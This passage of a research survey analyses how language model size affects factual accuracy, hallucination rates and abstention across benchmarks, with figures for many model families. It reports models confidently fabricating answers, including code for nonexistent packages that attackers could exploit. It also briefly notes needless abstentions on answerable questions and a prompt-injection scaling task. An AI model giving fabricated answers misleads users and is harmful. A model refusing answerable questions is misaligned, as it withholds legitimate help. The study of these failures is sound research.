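| Llama 3.1 | 8B to 70B | 5.3% to 15.6% | 92.6% to 84.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B to 32B | 0.8% to 10.5% | 98.4% to 88.5% |
| HyperCLOVA X SEED | 0.5B to 14B | 3.6% to 31.6% | 94.1% to 62.3% |
| Kanana 1.5 | 2.1B to 8B | 14.6% to 27.7% | 76.1% to 71.0% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 1.2B to 32B | 1.6% to 17.2% | 93.7% to 81.6% |

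In every family, the largest model answered more questions correctly than the smallest. The only drop between neighbouring sizes, from 3.6% to 3.3% in the two smallest HyperCLOVA X models, was well within the noise. Because most of the models attempted nearly every question, their wrong answers fell about as fast as their right answers rose. The gain per tenfold increase in size ranged from about 6 points for Qwen 3 to about 23 for Kanana. These gains are not due to size alone, since Google trained the larger Gemma 3 models on more text.

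Some models beat much larger ones from other families. HyperCLOVA X SEED 14B got twice as many questions right as Llama 3.1 70B, a model five times its size, and Kanana 2.1B beat Qwen 3 32B. On the English SimpleQA, Llama ranked first among the families and HyperCLOVA X eighth. Ko and colleagues suggest that the Korean developers used a higher proportion of Korean text, although few developers disclose their exact mix. Under Smith and colleagues' law, more frequent mentions of the facts would have raised the signal enough to make up for the smaller model size.

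### Why rare facts gain last

The fitted law shows how the benefit of size moves from common topics to rare ones. These are the quality scores it gives for three sizes of dense model:

| Scholarly works on the topic | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

The larger gain comes between 8 and 70 billion parameters on the most common topic, but between 70 and 405 billion on the rarest, even though that is a smaller proportional increase in size. Within a topic, larger models also recall less-cited papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base model and 589 for Hermes.

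Li's questions show the same pattern. He sorted them into seven tiers of obscurity. A tenfold increase in parameters added 7 points in the easiest tier, where small models already do well, 30 points in the fourth, and only 2 in the seventh, where models still mostly fail. The tiers are based on the order in which the reference models began to answer correctly, so the sorting itself produces some of this pattern.

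Accuracy depends on how often the particular fact appears in the training text, which can be much less often than its subject appears. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge while only a few give the year it opened. Among entities with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, Li found that models correctly answered 73% of questions about names but only 47% of those about founding or opening years. For the most obscure entities, the figures were 30% and 26%. *KGHaluBench* provides similar evidence. The rate of errors about which person or thing a question concerned fell from 55% in models of 8 to 32 billion parameters to 12% in larger commercial ones, while errors of detail fell much less.

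There is also evidence that models recall a fact better when it appears more often in their training text, and that the frequency is a cause. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports correlational and causal links between accuracy on a question and the number of training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. It estimates that models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text.

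This means that removing the remaining errors by size alone takes ever larger increases in parameters. At Li's rate of 16 points per tenfold increase, growing from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters gives the same improvement as growing from 100 billion to 1 trillion, although the second step adds a hundred times as many parameters. The linear trend cannot continue past 100%, and the sigmoid flattens near the top. Under Smith and colleagues' law, raising quality on a given topic from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 30 times the parameters, and going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes a further increase of roughly 40 times.

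DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in Smith and colleagues' study, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic, though their published, rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations to models between 20 and 30 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. They recommend retrieval for facts this rare.

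### Stored facts that models fail to recall

A model may answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate storage from recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply the missing name, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. To test recall, they asked plain questions in both directions, such as where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

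Gemma 3 1B had failed to store 85% of the facts, while Gemma 3 27B had failed to store 23%, as one would expect from its added capacity. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering without intermediate reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed pages, but it could recall only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. When such models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly.

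If this is right, a larger model would add little to what the best models already store about Wikipedia's subjects, and training those models to retrieve what they store would help more. The definitions somewhat exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, with about a hundred words of context, but as recalled only if the model passes all four plain questions. Wikipedia is also a source that most developers probably include in training. On Li's most obscure questions, the best models got only 22–28% right and reasoning did not help, which suggests that many of those facts are missing from the models. The findings also fit the signal-and-interference account better than they first appear to, since a fact can be stored but out of reach when interference drowns out its signal.

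### Long answers

A long answer gives a model many chances to make errors, and an early error can lead to more. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the individual claims in long answers and concluded that larger models deteriorate faster as they write. On the LongFact++ prompts, the share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer was 63% for Qwen3 0.6B and 11% for Qwen3 32B. By the end, that share had risen by 14% of its starting value for the small model and by 153% for the large one.

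These are relative increases from very different starting points. They imply that about 72% of the small model's claims were unsupported by the end of an answer, compared with 28% of the large model's. Even at its worst, the large model was far more accurate than the small one at its best, and over whole answers 75% of its claims were supported, compared with 37% of the small model's. Chakrabarti's finding that one error makes another more likely also compares models with different starting rates. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest Qwen3 model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. But the 8-billion-parameter model started from a much lower rate, 29% against 74%, so even just after an error it was less likely to make another.

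On the other two sets of prompts, however, Qwen3 32B had a slightly lower share of supported claims than Qwen3 14B (65% against 67%, and 37% against 42%). Increasing model size improves accuracy less reliably in answers of several paragraphs than in one-line answers.

### Errors that once grew with size

An older study, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. It used 817 questions, on subjects such as health and law, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for humans. The models had learned to imitate text from the web, and larger models imitate it better, including its misconceptions. Those misconceptions appear often in the text, whereas the studies of rare facts concern truths that seldom appear. Lin and colleagues thought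 that further training with a different objective was more promising than scaling up alone.

Researchers then ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find other tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes 11 such datasets and proposes four causes. One is that models imitate undesirable patterns in their training data, as in TruthfulQA. The other three have less to do with factual knowledge. For example, one is that models tend to repeat a memorised phrase when the instructions call for a changed version of it.

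*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the eleven tasks, performance fell as models grew but recovered once they were large enough. With one worked example in the prompt, the trend on every task became U-shaped or flat. *Inverse Scaling* reports the opposite pattern on a task about prompt injection, in which the text a model is processing contains instructions that it should ignore. Performance on that task first improved with size and then got worse.

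In current tests of factual knowledge, accuracy no longer falls as models grow. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models clearly tended to be more accurate on AA-Omniscience, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

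## Do larger models guess more when they do not know?

A larger model knows more, but it still cannot answer every question. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) reported that larger language models left fewer questions unanswered but gave wrong answers instead. They tested 32 models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. Those of known size ranged from 350 million to 176 billion parameters.

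Every question had a correct answer. Some asked for the sum of two numbers of up to 100 digits, and others for the word hidden in an anagram of 3 to 20 letters. Geography questions asked, for example, for the largest city within 98 km of Altea, in Spain. There were also multiple-choice science questions, from school to graduate level, and 73 kinds of text-editing task, such as extracting the domain from an email address. The researchers worded each question in 15 ways, taken or adapted from sources such as textbooks and exams. The models received no general instructions, so unlike in AA-Omniscience, they were not told that abstaining was better than guessing.

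This produced about 4.2 million replies, which simple pattern-matching rules sorted into correct, incorrect and "avoidant". With *i* incorrect and *a* avoidant replies, the researchers calculated

i / (a + i)

This is the same as AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, except that there is no category for partly correct answers. Zhou and colleagues call it ultracrepidarianism, an old word for giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about.

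Zhou and colleagues plotted the results against the amount of computation used in training, which depends on the number of parameters and the amount of text. With more computation, models gave more correct replies and fewer avoidant ones, and i/(a + i) rose sharply. This ratio can rise without any increase in wrong answers, as the 1,000-question example showed. But they also looked at wrong answers as a share of all replies. That share did not fall as computation increased, and it rose considerably among models without post-training.

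### Separating size from post-training

Nine pairs of models help separate the two influences. BigScience released six sizes of BLOOM, each in a raw version with only initial training on text and a version trained further on tasks written as instructions. Meta released three sizes of LLaMA 2, each in a raw version and a chat version trained further using human ratings of its replies. The models in each pair have the same size and initial training, so any difference between them comes from post-training.

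The tuned models avoided the question much less often than the raw ones and were wrong much more often. The change was smaller in the LLaMA family than in the GPT family, where avoidance fell drastically between GPT-3 ada, the smallest raw model, and text-davinci-003, a tuned model with 175 billion parameters. Avoidance then rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4.

However, post-training cannot explain why wrong answers increased with computation among the raw models, because they had none. In the raw BLOOM models, most of the extra computation reflects size, since the number of parameters grew from 559 million to 176 billion while the training text stayed between 350 and 366 billion tokens. But the trend lines pool BLOOM with the other families, and the first LLaMA models differed in both size and amount of training text. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1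 trillion tokens, and the 65-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion.

### What counted as avoidance

The main problem with this result is that many of the avoidant replies were not abstentions. Zhou and colleagues counted a reply as avoidant if the model refused, said it did not know, or produced output that they could not interpret as an answer. Much of the raw models' avoidance was of the last kind. A raw model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions or drift onto another subject.

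Suppose a raw model gets 20 of 100 questions right, gives 40 wrong answers and produces unusable text for the other 40. Wrong answers make up 40 of the 80 questions it did not get right, a ratio of 50%. A larger or tuned model that always replies in the right form might get 30 right and 70 wrong, for a ratio of 100%. The second model guesses every time it lacks the answer, but the first never declined to guess either, since its other 40 replies were text that a marker could not grade.

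The results by difficulty support this reading. If a model's avoidance reflected gaps in its knowledge, it should have been more common on harder questions, where the model was more often wrong. For most models and tasks, it was not. Zhou and colleagues found only a few weak correlations between difficulty and avoidance, including those for the last three GPT models on anagrams, geography and science. They also found that avoidance in tuned models was more often an explicit statement that the model did not know. They welcome this shift, but it was inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

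The change can still leave users worse off, because wrong answers are harder to spot than gibberish. In a second experiment, the researchers asked people, most of them not experts, to judge whether models' replies were correct. Participants often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could recognise as difficult. They checked answers reliably enough only for easy additions and many of the anagrams, where a proposed word is simple to verify.

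All the models date from 2020 to 2023, and the study excluded models that reason at length before answering or use outside tools. It therefore gives good evidence that wrong answers replaced non-answers in those three families, but much weaker evidence that larger models lost a tendency to abstain.

### AA-Omniscience from launch to late 2026

AA-Omniscience avoids much of this difficulty. Its "not attempted" replies are much more likely to be real abstentions, because it includes an instruction to abstain and nearly all the models it covers have had post-training.

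At launch, the largest open models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1, were the most accurate, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B scored higher on the index than the Kimi K2 models, which have more total parameters, because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 also beat much larger models on the index, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

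Results for some of the leading commercial models, and one cheaper one, show how the measures have moved since then:

| Date | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
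| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 49% | 22% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 12% |

The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. The 2025 error shares are calculated from the other two columns. The 2026 error shares are accuracy minus the index, and the hallucination rates are calculated from those shares, so rounding could put the rates off by about four points, or six for Claude Fable 5.2. The two Fable scores include some answers from a fallback model, and the last row comes from the harder version 1.1 of the test.

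When Claude 4.5 Haiku launched, Jackson and colleagues described it as more reliable than other models of similar accuracy. Haiku, the smallest model in Anthropic's range, guessed on 26% of the questions it did not get right, while GPT-5 guessed on 81%. Haiku gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 but also far fewer right ones, because it answered fewer questions and was no more likely to be correct when it did answer. Leaving aside partly correct replies, GPT-5 answered about 88% of the questions and got 44% of those right, while Haiku answered about 38% and got 42% of those right.

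Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the 2025 models and also the highest hallucination rate in the table, 88%. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the same rate. If two models guess at the same rate, the one that answers more questions correctly gives fewer wrong answers. At a hallucination rate of 88%, a model with GPT-5's accuracy would have answered 54% of all questions wrongly, whereas Gemini 3 Pro answered 41% wrongly.

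Google's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, improved in a different way, by guessing less. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis's leaderboard listed accuracy of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In April, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3.1 Pro an index of 33, the highest of any model, which implies that it answered 22% of questions wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro would have answered about 39% wrongly at its earlier hallucination rate. Wrong answers therefore fell by more than two-fifths without any gain in accuracy.

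OpenAI's models showed a similar pattern. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning setting and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which was only modestly more accurate. By contrast, the improvement from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.1 came mostly from greater knowledge. Fable's error share was 25 percentage points lower than GPT-5's, and its higher accuracy would have produced about 23 points of that drop even if it had guessed as freely as GPT-5.

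Developers may have trained their models with this kind of test in mind, since Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions to help them do so. There is little sign that models memorised these questions. When version 1.1 came out in October 2026, the scores of 86 models on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, according to Artificial Analysis. Developers could still have trained models more generally to abstain on short factual questions, which would raise scores on both sets and might not carry over to other tasks.

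### Low rates in both small and large models

In September 2026, the models with the lowest hallucination rates on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard were all fairly small. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate at 1%, followed by G9v3-3B at 12% and G9v3-39A5B at 13%. MiniCPM5-1B probably abstained on the great majority of questions, because a model with a billion parameters recalls few obscure facts.

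By December, two of Google's most capable models had the lowest rates on version 1.1. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting. LFM3-1.7B, which has about 1.7 billion parameters, came third at 8%. Both small and large models can therefore have very low rates.

Other leading models still guessed on about half of the questions they could not answer. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026) and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026), both at their maximum settings. These rates are close to the 57% implied for Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest accuracy of any model on the test.

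Gemini 4's caution means that it answers fewer questions. Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting was not among the top three in December, so its net score was no higher than the third-place score of 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, it can have answered no more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2. It must therefore have abstained or given only a partly correct answer on at least about a third of the questions. Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon to between 1% and 4%, unless its accuracy was very low.

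### What secret parameter counts leave open

Most of the models in the table come from companies that do not publish parameter counts. For example, OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Grok 4 is an exception, because Elon Musk, whose company developed it, said in November 2025 that it has 3 trillion parameters in total. Grok 4 had the same accuracy as GPT-5 and a much lower hallucination rate, but this comparison does not show the effect of parameter count because GPT-5's size is unknown.

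Accuracy is not a useful substitute for model size here, although Artificial Analysis took Gemini 3 Pro's high accuracy as a sign of large scale. Using it would only compare accuracy with the hallucination rate, two scores from the same test. Accuracy also depends on the training text, and Li's attempt to estimate the sizes of closed models from what they know proved unreliable.

Anthropic sells Haiku as its small model, Sonnet as its middle one and Opus as a large one, so the names give a rough order of size within its range. In November 2025 the hallucination rate was 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 48% for both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus. The larger models appear to guess more, but size may not be the reason, because the Opus model belonged to an earlier generation than the other two and Anthropic may have trained each of them differently.

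The figures are better evidence that something other than size affects the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at its high reasoning setting in October and 4% at its medium setting in December. A setting does not change the number of parameters, so if Google did not alter the model in between, size cannot explain the difference. The changes from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro and from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret, because those models may also differ in size. Still, accuracy usually rises with size, and in both cases it barely changed while the hallucination rate fell by about 40 points.

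Even if every parameter count were published, the rates would not be directly comparable, because each covers only the questions that the model did not get right, which were 61% of the total for GPT-5 and 84% for Haiku. Haiku's missed questions presumably include many that GPT-5 answered correctly, and a model may be more or less likely to abstain on those than on the obscure ones that both missed. A better test would compare how often each model guesses on the questions that neither can answer.

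### Families with published sizes

The figures that Ko and colleagues published for KoSimpleQA, the test of Korean culture described earlier, allow a comparison within families of known size. Dividing wrong answers by all answers that were not correct gives these rates for the smallest and largest model in each family:

| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 99% | 100% |
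| Llama 3.1 | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 | 99% | 99% |
| HyperCLOVA X SEED | 98% | 91% |
| Kanana 1.5 | 89% | 98% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 95% | 99% |

As models got larger, the rate at which they guessed when they did not know a fact rose by more than two points in two families, fell by more than two in one and hardly changed in the other three. Most of the small models already guessed nearly every time, so the rate had little room to rise. In most families the larger models also guessed almost every time, even though the rate had plenty of room to fall. The largest HyperCLOVA X model was the only one that abstained noticeably more than the smallest model in its family.

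### A case in which models declined hard calculations

*Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero, 2025) reports that larger models abstained more on a different task. The researchers gave five open models the raw data for 1,341 problems, such as packing items into as few bins as possible, and asked for a single number describing the data. Some numbers were printed in the data, like the capacity of a bin, or were easy to find, like the weight of the heaviest item. The hard questions mostly required a calculation over the whole list, such as the average weight of 1,000 items. The researchers instructed the models to return "null", an empty value, if they could not determine the number.

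The three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, consistently returned a number when asked for one directly, even a wrong one. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, often returned null on the hard questions, and in some settings did so almost every time. Unlike the Llama models, they reason before they answer.

Da Ros and colleagues then fitted a line relating the rate of null replies to model size. On hard questions, the rate rose by 7 to 8 percentage points with each doubling of parameters, while the share of answers within 1% of the true value rose by only 3 to 6 points. They concluded that larger gpt-oss models mainly decline more often on hard questions and are not much more accurate.

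The data do not establish that larger models guess more when they do not know. The line is fitted to only five models from two families, two of them gpt-oss models, and a slope this large would arise by chance about 38% of the time (p ≈ 0.38). The slope could also come entirely from the difference between the families. If the Llama models never abstained and both gpt-oss models abstained on 60% of the hard questions, the same calculation would give a slope of 7.7 points per doubling in model size and account for 26% of the variation. The reported slopes are between 7.2 and 7.9 points and account for 25% to 27%.

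Results for individual problems are mixed. For the average weight in the bin-packing data, Da Ros and colleagues give a figure for the typical error of the 120-billion-parameter model in all three data formats but no figure for the 20-billion one, which suggests that the smaller model returned no numbers. In one format of a problem about choosing items for a knapsack, only the larger model lacks a figure.

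Some of the null replies may not have been abstentions either. When the researchers asked the smallest Llama model to explain its reasoning first, it often reached its 512-token limit before giving a number, and the software recorded a null. Da Ros and colleagues treat the gpt-oss models' null replies as deliberate abstentions, but some could have the same cause. Those models had at most 1,024 tokens for both their reasoning and the answer, which is not much for adding up a thousand weights. The study by Zhou and colleagues has the same problem with its raw models, whose failures to produce an answer could be mistaken for abstentions.

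The difference between the two families is much clearer than any effect of size. Llama 3.3 70B has more than three times as many parameters as the smaller gpt-oss model, yet it gave wrong numbers where the gpt-oss model often gave no number. The gpt-oss models do not abstain this readily on every task. On AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues found that the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model was about as accurate as Claude 4.5 Haiku but guessed much more often when it lacked a fact.

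## Do larger models recognise questions that have no answer?

Every question in AA-Omniscience and KoSimpleQA has an answer, even if a particular model cannot give it, but some requests have none. A user may leave out a detail the answer depends on, start from a false premise, ask for something impossible or name a thing that does not exist. More knowledge would not let a model answer such a question as asked, so a larger model can do better only by detecting the flaw more often and acting on it.

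Recognising that a question has no answer seems to be a different skill from doubting an answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) sorted the questions in one test into those a model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those with no answer. In five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, separating answerable from unanswerable questions required a different signal from separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that guesses less about obscure facts may therefore be no better at recognising questions with no answer.

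### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench, which contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no agreed answer, rest on a false premise or concern facts that have changed since the model's training. Others depend on personal opinion, leave out necessary information or are too vague to interpret.

In a comparison of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, abstention recall (how often a model abstains when it should) hardly changed with size on average. The 8-billion-parameter model also came fairly close to large commercial systems such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

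That average covers very different tasks, so opposite trends can cancel out. More accurate models abstained more on school maths problems with key information removed, but less on questions whose answers had changed since training, perhaps because they remembered the old answer. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one dataset of known unknowns to almost zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. The flat line for Llama shows that size gives no general improvement, but size could still help with some kinds of question.

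Reasoning training had a clearer effect. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The models in each pair have the same size and initial training. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it fell even on maths and science questions, where such training raises accuracy. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt, but they still gave a definite final answer. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one maths dataset and fell on another.

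Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is a reward for correct final answers, which biases models towards giving a definite answer. Tülu 3 provides some support, because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. The early stages mostly raised recall, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered recall. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly reducing precision, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt improved the models' grasp of uncertainty.

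Very little training may be enough to make models abstain more often on unanswerable questions. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) started with small Qwen3 reasoning models that solved about nine in ten well-posed problems but invented answers to more than half of the unanswerable ones. Ten training updates on a single unanswerable arithmetic problem nearly tripled abstention on unanswerable graduate-level science questions. Abstention reached 72.5% in the 4-billion-parameter model and 67.5% in the 8-billion-parameter one, so the larger model did not abstain more often.

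### Impossible requests for code

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 impossible programming requests and 91 similar but solvable ones as controls, and gave all of them to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the 6,137 replies, and its agreement with human labels on a sample was 94%.

Most of the impossible requests belong to two families. The first covers theoretical impossibilities, such as counting exactly how many distinct items a stream contains, using a fixed amount of memory no matter how many there are. The second covers plausible names of things that do not exist, such as "express-fastrouter", supposedly a package on the JavaScript registry npm. A smaller third family includes misspelled names of real packages and altered versions of familiar problems.

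Across all models, 54% of replies to impossible requests were fabrications, in which the model wrote code for something that does not exist or cannot work. In 31%, the model pointed out the problem and did not write the code. Dasu and colleagues call this refusal, but it is abstention in the sense used here. The other 15% were sound answers, such as code that corrected a misspelled package name.

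Only one of the models' 1,547 replies to solvable control requests was a wrongful refusal. So when a larger model abstained more often on impossible requests, it was distinguishing them from solvable ones rather than refusing coding requests more often in general.

How much size helped depended on the kind of request. These are the shares of replies that were fabrications:

| Total parameters | Number of models | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent names | Nonexistent npm and Rust packages |
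|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B or less | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, fabricated code for all 22 of the nonexistent npm and Rust packages. Its reply to a request that named "dotenv-vault-lite" included an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Such errors can be dangerous, because an attacker who registers an invented name can get malicious code onto the computer of anyone who follows the instructions.

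Size does not explain all of the difference between the rows. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, and the five largest from 2025 and 2026. Dasu and colleagues also ran every model up to 32 billion parameters compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and the larger ones at full precision.

Comparisons within families give mixed results. Dasu and colleagues consider the two gpt-oss models their cleanest pair, and both fabricated on 46% of the impossible requests. The 120-billion-parameter version did slightly better than the smaller one on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and no better on invented names (80% against 79%). Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and 32B are at least as clean a pair, since they date from the same year and both ran in compressed form. The fabrication rate was 69% for the 7B model and 37% for the 32B. The gpt-oss models differ much less in active parameters (3.6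 and 5.1 billion), which might explain their tie, but Qwen3-Coder-Next uses only 3 billion at a time and had one of the lowest rates in the study, 27%.

### Why invented names are harder to catch

A likely reason for the split is that the training text contains evidence that some tasks are theoretically impossible, but usually none that an invented name is fake. For example, textbooks and lecture notes explain that counting distinct items exactly needs memory that grows with the number of items. A model that recalls this can apply it to a new request, and larger models recall more such facts.

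Since no page lists "express-fastrouter" as nonexistent, a model would have to infer this from its failure to recall the package. That inference is safe only if the model can recall nearly every real package. Most real packages are obscure, and recall of obscure facts is the last to improve as models get larger. The name is also made of familiar parts, since Express is a widely used web framework and routing is one of its main functions. A model can write convincing code from those associations alone.

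Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits two other results from Dasu and colleagues. Models fabricated code for 94% of the invented npm packages but were misled by only 14% of the misspelled names of real packages. A misspelled name closely resembles the correct one, which appears often in the training text. The rate for invented names also varied by programming language, at 94% for npm packages, 63% for Python modules and 33% for Java features.

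MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, did much better on plausible names than any other model, fabricating answers for 31% of them. However, it reasons at length, and on 28 of the 361 requests it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens without producing an answer. Eight of those 28 were solvable controls, so it failed to answer nearly one in eleven of the controls. With the limit raised to 131,072 tokens, five of the 28 requests still had no answer.

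Recognising a flaw does not always lead to abstention. In 19% of the fabrications, the response warned that the task might be impossible or that the package might not exist, but still included the code. The fabrication rate was 64% for requests worded as examples for internal documentation and 43% for requests worded as coming from someone learning the language. Each request had only one wording, so differences in what was requested may explain some of this gap.

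*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models on invented names outside programming. It recombines parts of real names to make 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and excludes any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. It counts any answer other than an abstention as a hallucination. Six models hallucinated on 16% of direct questions about whether the named thing existed and on 33% of questions about what it meant. The models could often tell that a name was invented, but wording the question as if the thing existed made them less likely to abstain.

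Jung and Gonen also compared different sizes of Qwen 3 and Llama 3. Averaged over four types of question, the hallucination rates were:

| Model | Invented terms | Invented events, works and places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 10% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 21% |

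The Qwen models improved steadily up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model did about as badly as the smallest on events, works and places. The larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one on both kinds of name, though it comes from a later release with different post-training. General caution may also explain part of the smaller model's advantage. Jung and Gonen found that the models with the lowest hallucination rates, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on things that do exist. Because the comparison across sizes covers only invented names, it cannot show whether the larger models had become worse at recognising them or were just more likely to answer any question.

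### Studies in which larger models did better

Two studies report that abstention improves with size within a model family. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models that answer questions about indoor video, as a household robot might. It paired 1,636 answerable questions with 1,636 that the model should decline, such as what is on the white cabinet when the video shows several white cabinets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 43% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 91% for humans.

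Wu and colleagues conclude that scaling improves abstention within the Qwen families but not across different architectures. Their figures for the ordinary versions of Qwen3-VL support a slightly different reading. Recall rose from 24% at 2 billion parameters to 34% at 8 billion, then slipped to 31% at 32 billion, while precision kept rising, from 67% to 88%. The sets of answerable and unanswerable questions are the same size, so these figures imply that the share of answerable questions on which the model abstained fell from 12% in the smallest model to 4% in the largest. The largest model was therefore much better than the smallest at telling the two kinds of question apart, but most of the gain after 8 billion parameters came from fewer needless abstentions. Reporting only recall, as most of the AbstentionBench results do, would hide that improvement.

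In the versions of Qwen3-VL that reason before answering, recall fell from 26% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest. This agrees with AbstentionBench on the effect of reasoning, and it means the trend with size can depend on post-training even within one model family.

Prompts telling models to abstain changed the results far more than size did, but also caused many needless abstentions. One such prompt raised the recall of Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 29% to 76%, but precision fell from 77% to 57%, and the model abstained on about 58% of answerable questions, up from about 9%. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gain on 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. Prompting raised the abstention rate of Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 from 16.5% to 93.6%. All of these instructions call for abstention, so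 the test does not measure how often the same prompt would stop a robot from doing something sensible.

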